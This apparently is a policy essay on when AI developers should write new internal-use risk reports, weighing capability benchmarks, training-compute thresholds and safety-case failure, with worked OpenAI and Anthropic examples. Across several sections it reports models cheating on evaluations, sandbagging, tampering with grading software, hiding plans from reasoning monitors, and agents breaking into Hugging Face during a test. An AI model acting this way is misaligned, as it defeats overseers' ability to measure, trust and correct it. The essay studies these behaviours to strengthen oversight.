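Cheating can do the opposite. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest figure counts cheating as failure, and the highest counts it as success. If a rule required a report when the time horizon doubled from a ten-hour baseline, Sol would not need one at the lowest figure but would at either higher figure. A developer should settle the scoring rule before it sees the results. It should also keep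 records of the cheating, because Delaney and colleagues treat such behaviour as evidence about motive.

The software connecting a model to a test, called a harness, can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on a benchmark in which a model has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out what to do. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model keep notes, and 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost $19,000 rather than $26,000 and used a lower reasoning setting.

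Although a common harness is fairer for comparing companies, an internal trigger is better based on tests with the most effective harness the company's staff can use, because the model will have that harness when it works on the company's systems. The developer should test the baseline model with its best harness too. Otherwise, the developer might mistake a better harness for a better model, or count the improvement twice.

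Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, makes a similar difference. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives Astra 43 points on its own index at the lowest setting and 57 at the highest. But Epoch lists GPT-5.5 with the same score at low and very high effort. A developer could make an old model more capable in practice by letting it think for much longer, without changing its score on Epoch's index.

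Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. A model may do badly because the prompt was poor, it lacked a basic tool, or it refused to answer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions with fewer refusals, working closely with the teams that trained the model, and allowing for better techniques discovered later. It says developers can use earlier models to estimate the effect of better elicitation when a new model is only slightly more capable, but need more experiments after a large jump. A quick test is therefore least reliable for the models most likely to need a report.

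A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Delaney and colleagues say that any argument based on a lack of capability has to account for this. They cite Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes checks for sandbagging in a 24-hour review before the model's internal deployment. A trigger based only on test scores is weakest against sandbagging, because a model that could hide its abilities could also prevent the report that would have examined them.

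Contamination, in which test questions or their answers appear in the training data, tends to inflate scores. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might include some of the old software vulnerabilities used in the tests, so it built a new version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Epoch also acknowledges that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are.

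Contamination may cause an unnecessary report, but saturation, weak elicitation and sandbagging can hide a dangerous model, which is worse. The Forum says that, for this reason, developers may choose to send too many models for further assessment. A high score should therefore be enough to trigger a report, but a low score should exempt a model from one only if the developer can show that it tried hard to get a higher score.

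### Which earlier model to compare with

A sensible rule would compare a new model with the company's previous best model, rather than the one it finished most recently. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that Epoch AI scores at about 149. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5.5, scored 158.6. Comparing the two would show a jump of almost 10 points, even though OpenAI already had a model at 157.9.

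Small improvements can add up unreported if each version is compared only with the previous one. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A coding agent that improved at that rate through weekly updates would gain about 0.27 points each time, so a rule that required a 4-point rise over the previous version would never apply to it.

Comparing each new model with the last one that had a risk report solves this problem. At the same pace, the 4-point rule would require a report about every 15 weeks. For any threshold of T points, the measured rise since the last report stays below T until a new report is due. If each model were instead compared with the one before it, ten rises of just under T could add up to almost 10T without requiring a report.

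A developer could also compare its internal models with the best model it has released. Delaney and colleagues first consider an internal system in scope if it poses a higher risk than any the developer has released, for instance because it is a next-generation model or because further training has made it a much better agent. They then ask whether the risk has increased since the previous report, so the last reported model is also a baseline. If the change has invalidated the old safety case, they want an update within 14 days. Minor changes, such as adding a single tool, don't count by themselves, but the quarterly report should cover them if they accumulate.

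Comparing new internal models with released ones is useful when a company stops releasing its best systems, because the public baseline stays fixed and every stronger internal model remains in scope. The weakness is that nobody may have properly analyzed the released model's internal use. A new internal model no more dangerous than a public one would be out of scope, even if nobody had considered what either could do with access to the company's training systems.

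The weakest baseline is the best model available from any company. It fits the idea of marginal risk, but it would exempt every developer behind the leader. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored about 153 on Epoch's index, and the best released model scored nearly 159. Meta could have started using an internal model 5 points better than Muse Spark without exceeding this baseline, even though a model with access to Meta's code is a risk to Meta regardless of what OpenAI sells. The baseline would also change often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

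A developer needs to keep a working copy of whichever earlier model it chooses for comparison, because as old tests saturate, the developer will need to run new ones on both models.

### A worked example with OpenAI's released models

There is no public series of scores for any company's internal models, so this illustration uses released models. It covers the OpenAI models that set a new company record on Epoch's index, starting with GPT-5, and assumes OpenAI had just written an internal use risk report on GPT-5. The rule requires a new report after a rise of 4 points. OpenAI didn't use this rule, and Epoch didn't design its index for this purpose.

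| Model | Release | Epoch score | Rise over previous best | Rise over last reported model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Start | Start |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | 1.0 | 4.7, report due |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
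| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 2.7 | 6.6, report due |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 (later scale) | About 5 | About 5, report due |

The rule requires three new reports, on GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Astra, if each model is compared with the last reported model, but only one, on Astra, if each is compared with the previous best model. In the second case, OpenAI's best model would have gained 11.3 points without a report by then. Epoch roughly equates 5 points with a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, so that gain would be almost a fivefold increase.

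Epoch published Astra's score on a later version of the scale, on which GPT-5.5 Pro scores about 162. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November.

A rule based on the index would not have flagged GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro overall. OpenAI released Sol in July 2026 and later described it as its previous frontier model for cybersecurity. A developer using this rule would have to add a separate cybersecurity trigger to decide whether Sol needed a report.

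#### When the scores themselves change

Epoch recalculates all its scores as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Pro's score as 159 in spring, and ProPakistani gave 160 in June. Epoch's later tables listed it as 161.3 and then 161.7. If a developer had reported 159 and never updated it, Astra would have appeared to be 8 points better instead of 5. Both scores need to come from the same edition of the index.

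Even with consistent scores, recalculation can change which models need reports. The 4-point rule requires reports on the same models in both editions. A 3.5-point rule would require reports before Astra on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro using the earlier edition, but on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 using the later one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro came out on the same day, but GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, so a revision of a fraction of a point could delay a report by that long.

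The scores are also uncertain within each edition. In the later edition, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1, with a 90 percent credible interval from 153.0 to 157.2. Since Epoch fixes GPT-5 at 150, the rise over GPT-5 is plausibly between 3.0 and 7.2 points, so it may be less than 4.

A developer therefore has to decide how sure it needs to be before a report is due. If it used the central estimate, the first report would be due in December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro. Waiting until the lower end of the interval passed 4 points would delay the first report by 12 weeks, to March 2026, with GPT-5.4. Using the central estimate is better, because uncertainty about a model's abilities is a poor reason to postpone examining its risks.

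### How large a rise should count

Changing the threshold shows what a developer gains and loses. The table below uses the same series of models.

| Threshold | Reports due, measured from last reported model | Reports due, measured from previous best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5: GPT-5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 Pro, 5.5 Pro, Astra | 3: GPT-5.2, 5.5 Pro, Astra |
| 3 points | 4: GPT-5.2, 5.4 Pro, 5.5 Pro, Astra | 2: GPT-5.2, Astra |
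| 4 points | 3: GPT-5.2 Pro, 5.5 Pro, Astra | 1: Astra |
| 6 points | 2: GPT-5.4, Astra | None |
| 10 points | 1: GPT-5.5 Pro | None |

A 2-point rule requires a report on every release date in the series except GPT-5 Pro's. A 10-point rule requires no new report for more than eight months after the GPT-5 report, and then doesn't require one for Astra, which OpenAI's own tests showed to be much better at exploiting software. A threshold of about 3 or 4 points looks reasonable for a general index, but the baseline matters more than the exact number. Raising the threshold from 3 points to 4 removes one of four reports, while switching the baseline of a 4-point rule from the last reported model to the previous best removes two of three.

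A threshold in points also implies a rough schedule. At a steady 14 points a year, the frontier moves 3.5 points a quarter, so a 3.5-point rule would produce about as many reports as a quarterly deadline. The rule is more useful than a deadline when the pace changes, because reports would come about twice as often if the pace doubled, and the company wouldn't have to keep writing new ones if its models stopped improving.

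No single threshold for a rise in scores will suit every ability. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a modest rise may not need an in-depth assessment when a model is far from dangerous capability, but that small gains can matter when it is close. A developer whose model almost meets its threshold for help with biological weapons should treat a small rise on biology tests as reportable, even if a much larger rise in mathematics wouldn't be. The Forum adds that many developers may set in advance a performance increase that triggers fuller assessment even when a model seems far from dangerous, since benchmarks can miss unexpected abilities. A general threshold of 3 or 4 points could serve that purpose, with smaller ones for the most dangerous skills.

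Any fixed threshold can treat two nearly identical models differently. In the worked example, GPT-5.5 is 3.9 points above the last reported model and needs no report, but a 4.0-point rise would require one. Delaney and colleagues reduce this problem by making the depth of a report depend on how much capability or risk has increased since the last report. A large jump calls for new red teaming, in which people try to make the model or its safeguards fail, and studies of how much the model helps its users. After a small rise, the developer can reuse recent tests and update only the parts of the safety case that have changed.

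## Training compute as a trigger

A developer can't test a model before training it, but knows roughly how much compute the training will take. Training compute is therefore the earliest available sign that a new model may differ from the last one. From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for new tests when a model's effective compute, which adjusts for better training methods, had risen fourfold.

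That adjustment is hard to estimate, and developers can now improve a model a great deal without adding much training compute. A large rise in compute is a good reason to test a model, but developers can't rule out the need for tests just because the rise is small.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed number of training operations, such as the 10^26 in the American statutes or the 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. It determines which models or developers a rule covers.

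A developer can't use an absolute compute threshold to decide when to write another report. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* notes that GPT-4 had apparently passed the EU's threshold already. A company that has trained one model above the threshold will usually train its next flagship above it too, whether or not the new model is far more capable.

The kind of threshold that could trigger a report on a new internal model is a relative one, which sets a ratio between the new model and a baseline, such as four times the compute. A company that went from 10^24 operations to 5 × 10^24 would exceed a fourfold threshold while staying below both legal thresholds. If it went from 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, it would be above both legal thresholds but not the fourfold one, because its compute would have risen by only half.

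### How effective compute works

Physical training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations.

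Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Effective compute takes this into account:

effective compute = physical training operations × algorithmic-efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is 1 for the baseline model. If new methods reach the same performance with a third of the operations, the new model's multiplier is 3.

Suppose the last model a company assessed used 1 × 10^26 operations and its new one used 1.5 × 10^26. If the company's methods have become three times as efficient, effective compute has risen by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times, and a rule that requires a new assessment after a fourfold increase applies. If they have become only twice as efficient, effective compute has risen by 1.5 × 2 = 3 times, and the rule doesn't apply. The efficiency gain needed to trigger the rule is about 2.7 times. People who agree on the number of operations may therefore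 disagree about whether the model needs an assessment, because they estimate the efficiency gain differently.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in performance equivalent to using K times as much compute to train the baseline model. One way to measure the increase is to train several models of different sizes with the old methods, plot their performance against their compute, and estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model.

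Small errors in this measurement matter because performance improves slowly as compute rises. Suppose a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Early research on language models found an exponent of about this size. Using four times the compute then lowers the loss by only 6.7 percent. A 1 percent error in the measured loss changes the compute estimate by about a fifth, so a true ratio of 4 could appear as anything from 3.3 to 4.9.

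Effective compute, measured this way, is a capability score expressed in units of compute. A developer can't calculate it until it has at least partly trained the model, and poor tests can distort it as they can any other capability score.

### How far the efficiency estimates differ

Anthropic's version 2.0 estimates that effective compute at the frontier grew about 35 times a year between 2018 and May 2024. That figure multiplies three annual factors, which are 4.2 for physical training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for post-training, meaning fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run. The post-training factor is Anthropic's own informal estimate.

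The figure for algorithms comes from Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 5.3 and 1.8 times. If the company in the example had trained its two models a year apart, the second model's effective compute would be 4.2 times the first's on Epoch's central estimate, with a range of 2.7 to 7.9 times. Including Anthropic's estimate for post-training would raise the central figure to 12.6 times.

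How often a rule applies also depends on what a developer counts. This table shows how many months a steadily improving series of models would take to reach each multiple at the growth rates Anthropic used.

| What counts towards the rise | Growth per year | Twofold | Fourfold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute only | 4.2 times | 5.8 months | 11.6 months | 15.0 months |
| Physical compute and algorithms | 11.8 times | 3.4 months | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
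| Physical compute, algorithms and post-training | 35 times | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |

So a fourfold rule could mean an assessment about once a year or more than twice a year. It is not entirely clear from Anthropic's text which applies, because its definition of effective compute refers to the performance of a pretrained model, one that has had only its main training run, but its 35-fold estimate includes post-training.

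### The fourfold, sixfold and twofold rules

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit that year, Anthropic described testing at regular intervals as compute scales up as one of the policy's two major components. The schedule depended on training rather than release, so it also covered models that Anthropic might never release.

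The fourfold interval was part of a plan to avoid training a dangerous model by accident. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a "safety buffer" of a sixfold increase in effective compute between the warning and the danger.

Suppose the tests give a warning at 10 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 60. A model tested at 9.9 units passes. The next test comes at four times that level, 39.6 units, where the model fails but is still short of the danger. While staff finish the tests, the company can increase effective compute to about 1.5 times that amount before reaching the danger. If the danger instead began at 30 units, only three times the warning level, the model would already be beyond it at the second test. Anthropic thought that more dangerous models might need tests at every doubling.

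Google DeepMind chose a longer interval in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024. It aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If it had relied on a sixfold buffer like Anthropic's, that interval would have left no time to run the tests.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a similar rule from the South Korean internet company Naver, which aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Naver suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator. The passage METR quotes from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework refers to meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, without giving a multiple.

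#### What Anthropic changed in 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met that standard if its effective compute, as judged by automated tests in areas relevant to risk, was at least four times that of the earlier model, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order an assessment in other cases.

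Because the baseline was the last assessed model, small increases would add up. But Anthropic counted gains in compute and gains from post-training separately. At its informal rate of 3x a year, six months of post-training multiplies the gain from compute by about 1.7. A model just under both limits could therefore be at almost seven times the baseline without automatically needing an assessment, which is more than the sixfold buffer in the first version.

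Anthropic hoped to finish an assessment and decide what to do within about a month of a model reaching the standard. If the model passed, staff would write a Capability Report arguing that it was far enough from dangerous thresholds. That report overlaps with an internal use risk report but is narrower, since it focuses on what a model can do and covers less of what staff allow it to do. If Anthropic didn't release a model publicly, it expected to share the evaluation details with a US government body rather than publish them.

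Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the fourfold and six-month rules unchanged. It still described measuring effective compute as an open research question and said Anthropic might replace the metric. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy around regular risk reports. The rewritten policy also relies less on compute to define when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Version 2.0 set the threshold at roughly a thousandfold rise in effective compute in one year, whereas version 3.1 refers to a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

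### Anthropic's review of its own compliance

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also reviewed how well it had followed the original policy. The review, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, found four shortcomings. Two of them concerned the timing rules and the buffer:

- Anthropic completed its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said that the delay gave its teams time to improve their methods.
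- It hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict the size of the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observations and rough predictions.

The three-day delay was a minor problem. The uncertainty about the buffer was more serious, because without knowing how far a model could improve between a warning and real danger, Anthropic couldn't show that testing at every fourfold increase was often enough. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

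The buffer was also harder to trust because some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without them, tests can give a warning too late, which uses up some of the buffer. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low.

Anthropic responded by relaxing both requirements. It extended the three-month interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next assessment. These changes may well have produced better tests, and outsiders would have struggled to discover the problems if Anthropic hadn't published them. But the changes also let a model keep improving through post-training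 for twice as long before the policy required another assessment.

### The case for using compute

A developer has to plan a large training run well in advance because it must reserve the chips for weeks. A cluster that performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second needs about 29 days to complete 10^26 operations. The first draft of the EU's code of practice relied on this kind of planning. According to The Decoder, it would have required developers to notify the EU two weeks before training a model above the threshold.

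Companies can also use compute to plan their risk assessments. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes a process for deciding which risks and tests are likely to be relevant to a planned model by comparing it with existing ones on expected compute and other factors. The process covers models that Meta plans to deploy only internally. A company that knows its next training run will use four times as much compute can book testers and start drafting a risk report while the model trains. If it waits for test results before doing either, its engineers may use the model for weeks before the report is ready.

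Counting training operations takes little effort compared with running dangerous-capability tests, and the count is hard to dispute. An auditor with access to the company's records could check it. Sandbagging can't lower the count, and saturated or contaminated benchmarks don't affect it.

These advantages apply mainly to physical compute. Effective compute adjusts for efficiency, which requires measurements from models, and two careful teams may reach different answers. Physical compute would be easier for a regulator to verify, but effective compute is a better indicator of whether the new model is an improvement.

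### What a compute threshold can miss

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, can improve a model without adding much to its total compute. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations for the main training run and another 10^25 for reinforcement learning on programming. The second stage might make the model a much better software agent, but total physical compute would be only 1.1 times the original.

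Anthropic meant its six-month rule to cover this kind of improvement. METR quotes a comparable rule from Microsoft, which checks its models at least every six months for progress from fine-tuning and tools. Both rules allow the same wait after a major improvement in reinforcement learning as after minor adjustments.

Training compute also leaves out inference-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. It misses any gain from letting an old model think for longer or running many copies on the same problem. The EU's code of practice accounts for this by listing inference compute separately from training compute among the possible trigger points for lighter tests. Others on the list are time, stage of development, user access and the tools or permissions available to the model.

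A compute trigger can also miss a distilled model. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, so the small model gains much of the large one's ability with far fewer operations. This matters less if the developer has already assessed the large model and uses both under the same safeguards, but more if the small model takes so little compute to run that staff can run many more copies of it. METR quotes a provision in OpenAI's framework that covers distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

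Even a company's flagship model may not need a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures. Epoch attributes the decrease to OpenAI's decision to put more effort into post-training a smaller model. If Epoch is right, a rule triggered by an increase in physical compute would not have applied to GPT-5. Effective compute might have reflected the improvement, but only if OpenAI had included the gains from post-training.

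A compute trigger can also give false alarms. A company might use five times as much compute on a training run and get a disappointing model because the data were poor. The only downside would be some unnecessary tests.

### Using compute as a first filter

These objections are strongest when compute alone decides whether a model needs a report. They are weaker if a rise in compute only prompts the developer to run tests that other events can also prompt. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) uses compute in this way. METR wrote it as a template for a hypothetical developer and says it does not represent what METR would recommend without regulatory requirements.

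In METR's example, the developer runs lighter, possibly automated tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks. It runs further tests before giving more teams access, adding new tools or using the model for significant internal operations. If the model's capabilities change materially, which the lighter tests may reveal, the developer carries out a full risk assessment. Internal use risk reports follow a separate three-month schedule, so a rise in compute doesn't make one due sooner.

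METR doesn't explain why it chose a doubling and leaves a space for the developer to justify its trigger points. At 35-fold annual growth, effective compute doubles about five times a year. Testing that often is manageable with automated tests but would be demanding for long studies with human participants.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy gave compute a more decisive role, requiring no further testing of a model that fell below the "notably more capable" standard. A low estimate of effective compute could therefore exempt a model that had improved substantially through a few months of reinforcement learning, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened. METR's approach would lead to tests after each phase of that training, regardless of the compute estimate.

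A developer can get most of the benefit by using physical compute for planning and effective compute for scheduling tests. If it plans to use several times more operations than it used for the last model it reported on, it can start preparing a report before training ends. A small planned increase shouldn't exempt a model from needing a report, because post-training may still make it much more capable.

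Testing at each doubling also makes the exact efficiency estimate less important. In the earlier example, effective compute rose by a factor of 3 or 4.5, depending on the estimate, and only the higher figure met the fourfold threshold. Both figures are above 2, so a developer using METR's interval would test the model and could base its decision about a new report on the results.

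## Models that are riskier without being more capable

A company can make its internal use of AI more dangerous without training a better model. It might remove a model's refusals, or let the model launch training runs that it could previously only propose. Capability scores and compute counts would stay the same in either case. A risk trigger covers such changes by requiring a new report when the safety case, the company's argument that its internal use is acceptably safe, no longer holds.

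In principle this is the best trigger, because it covers anything that makes the existing report wrong. It is also the hardest to apply, because the developer has to notice and admit that its own argument has failed.

### How a safety case stops holding

Delaney and colleagues want separate arguments about a misbehaving model and a malicious insider. These help in deciding when a new model needs its own report, because they can be used to see whether a change affects means, motive or opportunity.

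A misbehaving model's means include the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. A developer would check whether the model can tell a test from real use, exploit privileged access to computer systems, sway people's decisions about safety, or hide information in ordinary-looking text. Evidence about motive includes honeypot tests and incidents during real work, such as a model tampering with the software that grades its code. Opportunity depends partly on whether the model can extend its own permissions.

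An insider's means are their own skills plus whatever help the internal model gives beyond what public models offer. A model whose refusals are easy to get around gives more help. Even excellent vetting can't rule out a motive, and foreign agents are especially hard to catch. Opportunity depends on how many people can use the model, retrain it or reach its weights, and on whether sensitive operations need more than one person's approval.

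A change may weaken only one of these six arguments. For example, if a company gives 50 more contractors access to a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, insiders have more opportunity to misuse it, but the model is no more likely to misbehave on its own.

Arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm are the first to fail, largely because developers are working to make their models more capable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes this point about a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. It concluded from tests that the model didn't have both. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness and some of the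 abilities behind stealth make an AI product more useful, so the developer will be trying to add them. They wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm takes so much skill. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both disasters required only access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

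These examples show how much damage access alone can cause, and why a new permission can matter as much as a new skill. But they are weaker evidence than they look. Knight's loss was less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a mark of severe harm. Both events were also accidents, so they don't show that a model could do the same thing on purpose without anyone stopping it.

### The decision tree

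Delaney and colleagues set out a decision tree for working out what a developer owes its regulator when an internal system changes:

1. Scope: does the system pose a higher risk than any the developer has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safety and oversight features, or come from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If the answer is no, the developer owes nothing beyond its existing legal duties.
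2. Validity: has the previous safety case failed? The answer is automatically yes if there isn't one. It is also yes if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has risen since the last report, and a significant, unforeseen safety or security incident should prompt a new case too. If much of the argument has failed, the developer sends a comprehensive update within 14 days. If only part has failed, it sends a targeted update on the affected factors in the same time.
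3. Date: have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer sends a quarterly report, which can be much like the previous one if it has introduced no new high-risk system.

The larger the change in risk, the more detailed the report needs to be. A major increase calls for control evaluations, in which a model deliberately tries to get past the company's safeguards, while a routine quarterly report can mostly update figures such as the number of people with access. If the company uses several similar models, it can report on the riskiest one and explain why the report's argument also applies to the others.

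The exemption for minor changes covers fixing a bug in a tool, adding a single tool, and updating the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. It is sensible for most new tools, such as one that reads staff calendars, but too generous for a few. A tool that starts training runs, for example, could invalidate the whole argument about opportunity. A better exemption would cover any tool that gives the model no access beyond what the last report assumed.

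The validity question is also ambiguous. Suppose the last safety case required monitoring software to catch at least 80 percent of planted sabotage, and it caught 95 percent in tests. If the rate falls to 90 percent, the risk has risen, so one part of the test requires a report. But the safety case's argument still holds, because the rate is above the required minimum. Whether the argument holds is the better criterion, provided that the developer wrote down the 80 percent minimum beforehand. Otherwise the developer can always decide afterwards that the new figure is good enough.

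### Two baselines and a late deadline

The scope question compares a system with the developer's own released models, while the validity question compares it with the last report, so the answers can conflict. Suppose a company reports on an internal model in January and releases a more dangerous one in March. In April it starts using a new internal model that is riskier than the January model but slightly less risky than the March one. The January safety case no longer describes what the company is running, but the new model is out of scope, so the developer never asks whether the old argument still holds. Asking about validity first would fix this, but the developer would have to assess more systems.

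A different weakness of the 14-day rule is that it lets a developer start using a system before finishing its update. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. A 14-day deadline counted from the first internal use would have fallen on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement, which is far better than waiting for a release. But the model would already have been in use inside the company for two weeks, and some experimental variants don't last that long.

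A company could deal with this by having staff settle why the system is safe enough before they switch it on, then using the 14 days to write that up for the regulator. This wouldn't work for an incident or a newly discovered fault, because the system is already in use by then. In those cases the company also has to decide whether to restrict the model while reconsidering whether it is safe enough.

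### Five hard cases

#### A helpful-only variant

A developer might make a helpful-only version of a model it has already reported on. A capability trigger wouldn't apply, because the new version is no more capable than the old one and a careful developer will already have used such a version for its dangerous-capability tests. The risk trigger might apply, because the new version has fewer safety features than anything the company sells, which puts it in scope.

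Whether an update is due then depends on what the last report assumed. If that report described 20 testers using helpful-only models under full logging, giving the same 20 people another such model would change little, but giving it to 2,000 engineers would undermine the report's argument about insiders. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report how many people can use versions with reduced filters, and that number would make a simple trigger for updates.

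#### A model that reasons outside human language

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. A developer could instead build a model that reasons in vectors, long lists of numbers that people can't read. Even if the new model scored the same as its predecessor, it would weaken all three arguments about misbehaviour, because it could plan in secret, monitoring software would have less to check, and staff would find it harder to tell why it behaved well in a test.

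The developer would have less evidence that the model is well behaved, even if it is. The safety case depends on that evidence, so a comprehensive update is reasonable.

This case is easy to spot because engineers choose the design deliberately. A gradual loss is harder to notice, such as when a model's written reasoning becomes shorter and more cryptic over several rounds of training. To catch that, the developer would have to regularly measure how much planted misbehaviour its monitors can detect from the reasoning alone, and set in advance the detection rate below which a new report is due.

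#### An old model with new permissions

Suppose a company lets a model it released last year merge code into its training systems without human review. The model is now riskier than the version on sale, because a customer's copy can't alter the company's next model. Delaney and colleagues' guide counts released models with expanded access as internal use. The three examples under the scope question mention capability, safety features and training, but not permissions. A developer who wanted to avoid a report could read them too narrowly and argue that the model is no riskier than the one on sale because it is the same model.

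Far wider use raises the same problem. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. If a safety case doesn't say who will use a model and for what, wider use can't contradict it. A risk trigger therefore works only if the developer has written down the limits of its safety case.

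#### A training error that weakens monitoring

Anthropic has accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning at least twice, according to Delaney and colleagues. The incidents affected Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model penalized for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave out its bad plans and carry them out anyway. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the incident involving Mythos Preview had affected that model's reasoning in general.

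Discovering such an error doesn't make the model more dangerous, but it does change the argument that the model is safe. A rule that tests whether the safety case still holds would catch an error made before the last report, but a rule that tests only for rising risk would miss it, because the risk hasn't risen since then. The scope question is also a problem here, because Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were publicly available. An internal copy with ordinary permissions is no riskier than the released version, so the decision tree would end at the first step.

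Developers don't always plan for newly discovered risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Google DeepMind for not describing how risks it found through monitoring after deployment would lead to new risk modelling.

#### A serious incident at another company

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Should Google or Anthropic have written a new risk report on their own models in response?

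Delaney and colleagues treat egregious misalignment in any company's model as evidence about how hard alignment is, and want developers to explain why they don't expect the same in their own models. But reopening every safety case after every incident would be excessive. Checking whether the incident contradicts something in the company's own argument is more practical. A company that relied on its test agents being unable to reach outside systems would have had good reason to write an update within 14 days, much more than one that required a person to approve every command.

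### What counts as a significant change

Charnock and colleagues propose a report at any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, but they admit that "significant change" still needs concrete triggers. They mention the failure of a safety case as one candidate. They also want developers to report new privileged uses even when the old safety case already covers them, because important uses could otherwise go unrecorded. A short entry would be enough for these uses, since the safety case's argument hasn't changed.

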